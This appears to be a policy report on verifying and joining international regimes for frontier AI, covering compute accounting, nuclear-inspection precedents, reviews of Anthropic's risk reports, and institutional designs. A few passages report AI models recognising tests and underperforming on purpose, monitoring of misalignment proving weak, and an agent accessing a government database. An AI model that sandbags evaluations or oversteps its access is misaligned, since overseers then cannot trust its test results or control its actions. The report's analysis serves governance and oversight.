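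Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that both sides could vet. A network tap would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner had declared. Alternatively, power meters and other sensors would estimate a site's total computing, so that inspectors could check whether the declared work accounted for it. Owners could fit some of these devices to chips they already have. The tap can reveal more than the sensors, but it also handles much more of the owner's secret data. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

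Employees could provide evidence much sooner. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, and also consider staff interviews. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer who reported to inspectors from a rival bloc might face prosecution as a spy. A treaty would need to define narrowly what employees may report, keep their reports confidential and protect them.

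Combining several verification methods works better than using one only if together they cover every kind of violation. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a hidden data centre but only a 30% chance of noticing undeclared work at a known one. A government that wanted to cheat would use the known site, and better satellites would not raise the 30% chance of detection there. This is why Baker and colleagues wanted each of their six layers of checks to cover both declared and undeclared computing.

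*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use shutdowns to make up for unfinished verification technology. Inspectors would continuously monitor chip use at declared sites. Where they could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Switched-off chips would reveal no trade secrets, but their owners would lose the income from them. Governments would probably agree to this only if they feared AI more than falling behind.

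### What evaluators can learn from a willing developer

Foreign inspectors would probably start with less access and goodwill than American evaluators already have at American companies. The research group METR has reviewed several developers with their permission, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Competitors can therefore accept the same assessor, although these four are all American and took part voluntarily.

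Anthropic's assessment of its own models shows how hard it is to judge their risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models pose little danger from misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. According to the report, the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice, and its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

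In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which will stop being reassuring as the models improve. They considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

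Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. After reading examples that the public version left out, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government with only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

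METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger of AI automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from models available in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Even with extensive internal data, METR could say only that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold, so a treaty should not depend on a rival's inspectors knowing exactly when a developer crosses one.

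Direct tests of a model can mislead too. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged that models may recognise a test and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model can hack, but a model that can hack may still score low. An agreement that kept models below some level of capability would therefore rely on the weaker kind of evidence, low scores.

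For now, blocs could more realistically check whether developers kept their commitments than whether their models were safe. An inspector can confirm that a company ran an agreed test on a particular model, gave outside evaluators access, and reported the result before release. These steps do not guarantee safety, but a rival could verify them without settling questions that the developer's own researchers still argue about.

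### Secrecy and openness

The most useful evidence about a developer is often what it least wants competitors to see. In another study published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR, Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

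Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying that details of the speed-up would give others a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That argument would apply more strongly to inspectors from China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledged, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish.

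Secrecy also leaves a rival to plan for the worst, but governments can be reassured without knowing everything about each other's models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) studied how states might verify five families of possible agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describing their work, says an ideal scheme would show one party that another was keeping the rules while protecting the most important secrets of both. IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the study, says in a summary of the same title that the researchers chose pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make their conclusions more robust.

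How close inspectors can come to this ideal depends on the rule. To enforce a limit on training compute, they need to know only whether a run stayed below it, not the model's parameters or training data, and a trusted device could give them that yes-or-no answer. A rule against letting AI automate too much research would be much harder to check this way, because the evidence that a company had complied would also show how its research worked. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. That seems achievable for things that can be counted, such as computing operations, but much less certain for judgements about safety.

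Verification equipment can also give one government leverage over another. Some proposed chips would enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. If one government controlled that mechanism, it could threaten to shut down its rival's data centres in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. China would probably want at least that protection, since most of the world's advanced chips use American designs.

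### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the nuclear agency's tools might apply to AI. Material accounting is the most natural to borrow. For example, a site with 30,000 chips has three million chip-days available over 100 days. If its owner declares 2.1 million for training, 600,000 for serving users and 250,000 for idle time and repairs, then 50,000 chip-days, or 1.7% of the total, are unaccounted for.

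Measurement error might explain the gap of 50,000 chip-days, as it might at a nuclear plant. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the gap is about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is too little for a secret training run that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but 17 times the threshold at which the EU counts a language model as general-purpose. An inspectorate could therefore tolerate the gap under a treaty on the largest training runs, but not under one that tried to cover every general-purpose model.

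Accounts are less informative for AI than for uranium. Stolen uranium shows up as a shortfall, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the accounts. Inspectors can also reweigh a store of uranium, whereas they can't measure last month's computing unless a record was made before anyone became suspicious. They also have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is.

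For checking AI, the way nuclear inspectors divide their work may be more useful than their instruments. The IAEA and the regional inspectorates sample the same nuclear material. Two AI institutes could similarly test the same version of a model under the same conditions, using a hash to confirm the version. If their results differed, they would at least know that they had tested the same model.

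The compromise over Brazil's hidden centrifuges at Resende also suggests a way to inspect data centres. Inspectors might check the number of chips, the electricity used and the total amount of computing without reading a company's code. But the Resende talks took months, and AI companies release new models so often that governments would need to agree on what inspectors may check before the first inspection.

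Even good verification methods will sometimes flag sites that are following the rules. If a test wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites and inspectors visit 200 sites a month, they will raise about 24 false alarms a year. Between rivals, any of these could become a diplomatic crisis. The nuclear agreements send such problems to a committee first, and the US–China incident channel might be able to do the same for AI. Refusing to cooperate should still count against a state, as Shavit and Baker et al. both argue, because otherwise a violator could avoid detection by refusing inspections.

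### Recognising tests, sharing teams or creating an inspectorate

Under mutual recognition, each bloc would test its own developers and accept the other's results. This exposes the fewest secrets, since no foreign inspector enters a laboratory. But it requires the most agreement beforehand, because neither bloc sees how the other obtained its results.

The blocs would have to agree on which models to test, whether to remove their safeguards and what score counts as dangerous. Anthropic has warned that even the format of the questions and the arrangement of the answers can change results (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). The number of attempts allowed also matters. Suppose a model succeeds in one of every five attempts at a hacking task. Testers who allow one attempt will record a success rate of 20%. If they allow ten independent attempts and require only one success,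 the rate will be 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. A regulator could therefore consider the same model acceptable under the first test and alarming under the second.

Mutual recognition has been slow even between allies with established methods. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but they did not start doing so until 2017. American regulators did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all EU members until 2019. For frontier AI, the classified American test of cyber capabilities would be an obstacle even between allies. Between the United States and China, recognition would also mean letting each country inspect itself, which the Soviet Union refused to accept from West Germany and its allies.

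A general inspectorate would use its own staff to examine everyone, so no bloc would have to trust a rival's testers. Its founders would have to define which sites and models it covered and what access its inspectors had, but they could leave many technical details to the staff, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left them to later agreements with the IAEA. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes such checks for only the most capable systems, based on monitoring compute. It warns that a scheme without China would become a Western club and invite a rival set of standards. American consent is at least as doubtful. The column reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated his rejection of centralised international control at the UN Security Council in September 2026.

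Joint teams could begin with the fewest common definitions, because inspectors who see the same evidence can find out where their definitions differ. American and Chinese inspectors might count chips together at one site in each country, as Argentine and Brazilian inspectors do with each other's nuclear material. The two governments would have to agree on access and on what to count, but not on a theory of AI risk. Each country's inspectors would learn something about the other's equipment, so both governments would probably offer older sites first.

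Rival blocs could start by testing capable models that are already public, which would not expose any secrets. American and British officials have assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, without access to its developer's computers. American and Chinese institutes could each run the same hacking tests on such a model and compare scores. If the scores differed, the institutes could look for the reason in their methods before either had to rely on the other's word about a model it could not examine.

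## How could regional regimes be joined into a general one?

Governments can connect regional regimes without abolishing them, as they did when the IAEA began checking Euratom's nuclear material accounts. For AI, the main options are a UN-linked institution, an organisation that certifies jurisdictions, a small group of states that admits more members over time, a US–China agreement that others join, and a network with no central body. To oversee frontier AI, any of these must cover the places where developers train models, let outsiders check compliance, and stop developers and states from switching to laxer rules. None can do all three without the United States, which has publicly rejected global control of AI.

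### The Security Council exchange

On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to convene a meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. On the same day, the prime minister of Australia, which has little say over how OpenAI trains or tests its models, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

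Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (FinanzNachrichten, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate by sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

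China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony and warned that rival technology cliques would produce incompatible standards. The Russian outlet CNews reported that he wanted a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible. China presents the UN as the proper centre of such a system, and one of WAICO's stated tasks is to support the UN's role. Beijing risks little by taking this position while Washington opposes a UN body. A consensus rule would also let China block anything it disliked. Nobody has yet tested whether China would admit UN inspectors to its laboratories.

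Trump restated the American position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but reports of his wording differ. He opposed "any form of robust regulation" according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House press pool reports, and "any form of globalist regulation" according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. The "globalist" wording leaves room for national laws and deals between two governments, which the "robust" wording might rule out. In both versions, he also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

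### A UN-linked institution

Two days before the Council met, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
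- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

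The Finnish page lists 22 signatories, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. They represent the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Support for the Call comes from more than one bloc. South Africa is a founding member of WAICO, while Australia, Singapore and the Emirates joined the United States in a Pax Silica declaration in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. But the original signatories include none of the Security Council's five permanent members, and no signatory country has a developer of the most advanced models.

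The Call is not binding, creates no agency, sets no capability thresholds and requires no testing, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Its signatories also did not settle who would pay for the institution or what its voting rules would be. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into laboratories, or only publishing test methods for national regulators to use.

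Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Under a similar arrangement, the EU's AI Office would examine AI models sold in Europe, and the UN institution would repeat some of the tests before reaching its own conclusion. Regional regulators could handle most cases first, as Articles 52 to 54 of the UN Charter envisage for local disputes. But ASEAN and the African Union have no inspectorates for frontier AI, so the institution would have to inspect models there itself or help build regional bodies first.

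The General Assembly could vote to create such an institution, because no state has a veto there, but it could not oblige the United States or China to admit inspectors. If they refused, the institution could test their companies' models only with the developers' permission or once the models were publicly available. If they agreed, this design would best allow outsiders to check compliance, since a country can more easily trust inspectors from many states than inspectors from a rival. Universal membership would also leave developers few places to move to avoid the rules, but to get every government to join, negotiators might have to weaken the rules so much that developers would have little reason to avoid them.

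Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing AI and computer-crime laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. Governments could do this while they negotiate, but it would not replace an agreement, because the EU's rules apply only to models with a connection to its market, and prosecutors usually act after an intrusion.

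UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports exploring an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the UN's digital compact, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). That session is an obvious occasion for the Call's supporters to move from exploring an institution to securing a mandate to negotiate one.

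### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would assess governments and leave companies to national regulators. It would certify jurisdictions whose AI oversight met international standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. Both restrictions could be conditions of certification, in which case a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified jurisdiction would risk losing its own certification.

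Aviation partly works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately judges whether foreign regulators meet those standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's regulator, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. The restriction applied even to carefully run airlines, which gave them a reason to press their government for better oversight.

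The international system against money laundering is an even closer precedent for joining regional regimes. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its members review one another's laws and enforcement, and it publishes lists of jurisdictions with serious weaknesses. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to their own members, which extends the system to some 200 jurisdictions. The FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors take its lists into account. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that being put on one of these lists, the "grey list", reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

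Since 2013, FATF reviewers have also rated how well a country's system works, separately from whether its laws meet the standards. An AI organisation would need to do the same, because a government could copy the EU's AI Act without hiring anyone to enforce it.

Certification can stop companies from moving to countries with no safety rules only if certified states control enough of the market. Losing sales in those states has to cost a company more than it would save by moving. The EU's leverage over foreign developers works the same way. Certification therefore needs a large group of buyers from the start, which makes the EU an important potential founder.

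The threat would work much better against a small haven than against the United States. The current American system would probably fail a strict review, because the White House Accord carries no penalties, but few countries could do without American AI. Import bans would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can identify a shipment of chips but not which model helped design a car part. The scheme would not cover training for purely military use, since Trager and colleagues designed it for civilian AI.

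Reviewers would mostly examine regulators, so they would need access to fewer company secrets than inspectors who tested models themselves. That should make the scheme easier for governments to accept, but it would also reveal less, because a competent regulator may still miss a dangerous model.

### A club that grows

Chatham House has recommended starting with small coalitions and expanding them later. The founding members can try out rules without waiting for every government, an approach Amodei proposed for democratic states. The Financial Action Task Force grew this way, from 16 members to 40 by 2023.

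France brought together a group of this kind on 9 November 2026. Its members agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, and all except France had already signed the September Call. Ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong.

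Two leading American developers joined the Paris Call directly, so it reaches some of the most important training sites without the US government's signature. That is an advantage over the September Call, but a company can leave more easily than a state can change its laws, and Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit reported that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth. Outsiders will be able to check compliance only as far as the companies let them.

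A club also has to give outsiders a reason to join. The economist William Nordhaus argued in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that countries will stay out of a costly agreement and still benefit from it unless members penalise them, for instance with tariffs. The Paris Call is open to new signatories but does not penalise those that don't join. Its members could reserve something useful for themselves, such as detailed test results. They would do better to share urgent warnings with everyone, since an agent that attacks a non-member may later attack a member.

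Pax Silica offers cooperation that many governments want but has no model safety requirements for them. If the United States added a testing requirement, Pax Silica would have both strict rules and a strong incentive to join.

A club of countries could stop growing at the edge of a bloc. Fu's complaint about technology cliques suggests that China would be reluctant to join a club whose rules its rivals had written. The Montreal Protocol's members won over China and India partly by creating a fund to help cover developing countries' costs. If a club's members want China to join, they should therefore leave some of the rules open to negotiation.

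### A US–China agreement that others join

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the most training sites with the fewest parties, because the two countries have most of the world's AI compute and nearly all of the leading developers.

The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests shows how other states might join an agreement that a few negotiate first. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in July, and more than 100 states had signed by the time it took effect that October. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections. For AI, governments could similarly begin with a limit on very large training runs, which would be easier to check than a model's safety.

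France and China refused to sign the test ban, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A state that can build its own frontier models could also stay out of an AI agreement. The United States and China could try to prevent this by jointly withholding chips from any state that refused to join. That would leave few places to escape the rules, but it would not stop the two governments from agreeing to relax the rules for themselves.

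Trump has shown little interest in going that far. After the September summit he told reporters that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI, because a country in the lead does not open up to its rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported that the two countries plan to exchange practices for testing models before release. That exchange could still lead to something broader. If the two governments published whatever test they agreed on, other countries could adopt it without first joining a treaty.

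### A network with no centre

Some scholars doubt that any single design can cover AI. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected several institutions to emerge, each handling part of the work. In Brookings' *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favoured distributed cooperation among governments, standards bodies and researchers, which participants could adjust as they learned.

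This approach has the practical advantages that it can use existing institutions and comes closest to what Kratsios recommended at the Security Council, since each country keeps its own regulator and shares what works. It also resembles current practice. In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance moving at three scales, through coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's processes, and thought these efforts might eventually meet at the UN.

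A network can oversee a training site only if the government responsible for that site already does. Its members can still help one another check compliance. Since 2024, government AI institutes from countries including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore have run joint tests, which show whether different teams get the same result from the same model. China has not been part of that group, so the network lacks the link between blocs that would matter most.

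The weakest point of a network of regimes is that one member can attract developers by dropping its rules, and the others can share their concerns but have no agreed response. More forums would not solve this, but a few common definitions would at least make it easier to detect. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Someone would have to maintain the definition and collect the reports, so even a network would need a small central body.

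### How the designs compare

| Design | Does it reach the training sites? | Can outsiders check compliance? | Can developers or states escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN-linked institution | Only with American and Chinese consent | Yes, if inspectors get access | Few places to go, but the rules may be weak |
| Certified jurisdictions | Through each national or regional regulator | They can review the regulator, but learn less about the models | Difficult if certified states are a large market; easier for a great power |
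| Growing club | Those of members and of companies that sign | As far as members and companies allow | Yes, until members penalise outsiders |
| US–China agreement | Nearly all | The two parties might check each other; others depend on them | Difficult if both withhold chips, but the two could relax their own rules |
| Network | Only where a national regulator already does | Through joint tests and shared reports | Yes |

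Governments can combine these designs, since each could supply something another lacks. The Paris Call's members could develop tests, and the United States and China could apply some of them to a narrow danger. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A certifying organisation could then check whether regional and national regulators enforced the common rules, and report to the UN.

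Certification is the best way to connect regional regimes, because a bloc such as the EU can keep its own law and inspectors while outsiders judge the results. It is a much weaker first step towards controlling frontier training, since the United States could ignore it. A US–China agreement would be a better first step but a worse way to connect regional regimes. The United States might accept certification more readily if it began as an extension of such an agreement, which American officials would have helped to write. Western Europe similarly accepted IAEA checks once its own inspectorate had a role in them.

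### What states with little compute could demand

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but every design needs something from them. A UN-linked institution would ask them to contribute money and adopt standards for models that others build. In return, they could demand votes on the capability thresholds, posts for their own experts and access to the test results. The September Call already promises countries in every region access to evaluators. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the Call because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

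Certification would be hardest for small states, which would have to pass laws, hire specialists and perhaps give up cheap models from uncertified countries. They could reasonably ask for money, training and time to comply, or for permission to share a regulator. Six eastern Caribbean states have a single aviation authority, and the FAA rates them together. Several African or Southeast Asian governments could similarly set up a joint AI regulator and seek certification as a group.

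A growing club would ask late joiners to accept rules its founders wrote. Late joiners could make signing conditional on changes to the rules, as China and India did with the Montreal Protocol, but a small country would have to bargain as part of a group to have similar influence. A US–China agreement would give other states even less say, yet it would rely on countries such as Malaysia to monitor who rents chips in their data centres. Those countries should ask to receive incident warnings too, because the current channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

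Attending every forum in a network takes more diplomats and specialists than poor countries can spare. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, recommends funded seats for developing countries in global governance. It also wants donors to treat compute access as infrastructure, and language and data resources as public goods.

Regional demands for computing power could conflict with oversight. French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). If every region built sites large enough for frontier training, inspectors would have many more places to watch, and more governments could block a limit on the largest training runs. Auditing a model takes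 far less hardware than training one, so wealthier states could pay for regional testing centres and reserve time for poorer countries at shared, monitored data centres without helping each region train its own frontier model.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons similarly accept inspection in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries with little compute have some power to bargain for such a promise on AI. Some have minerals, cheap electricity or land for data centres, and many have growing markets. They also have most of the votes in the General Assembly, where 128 of the 194 statements in the September 2026 debate mentioned AI. They would get more by bargaining together before a treaty is finished, because developers and great powers can easily replace any one of them as a market or a site.
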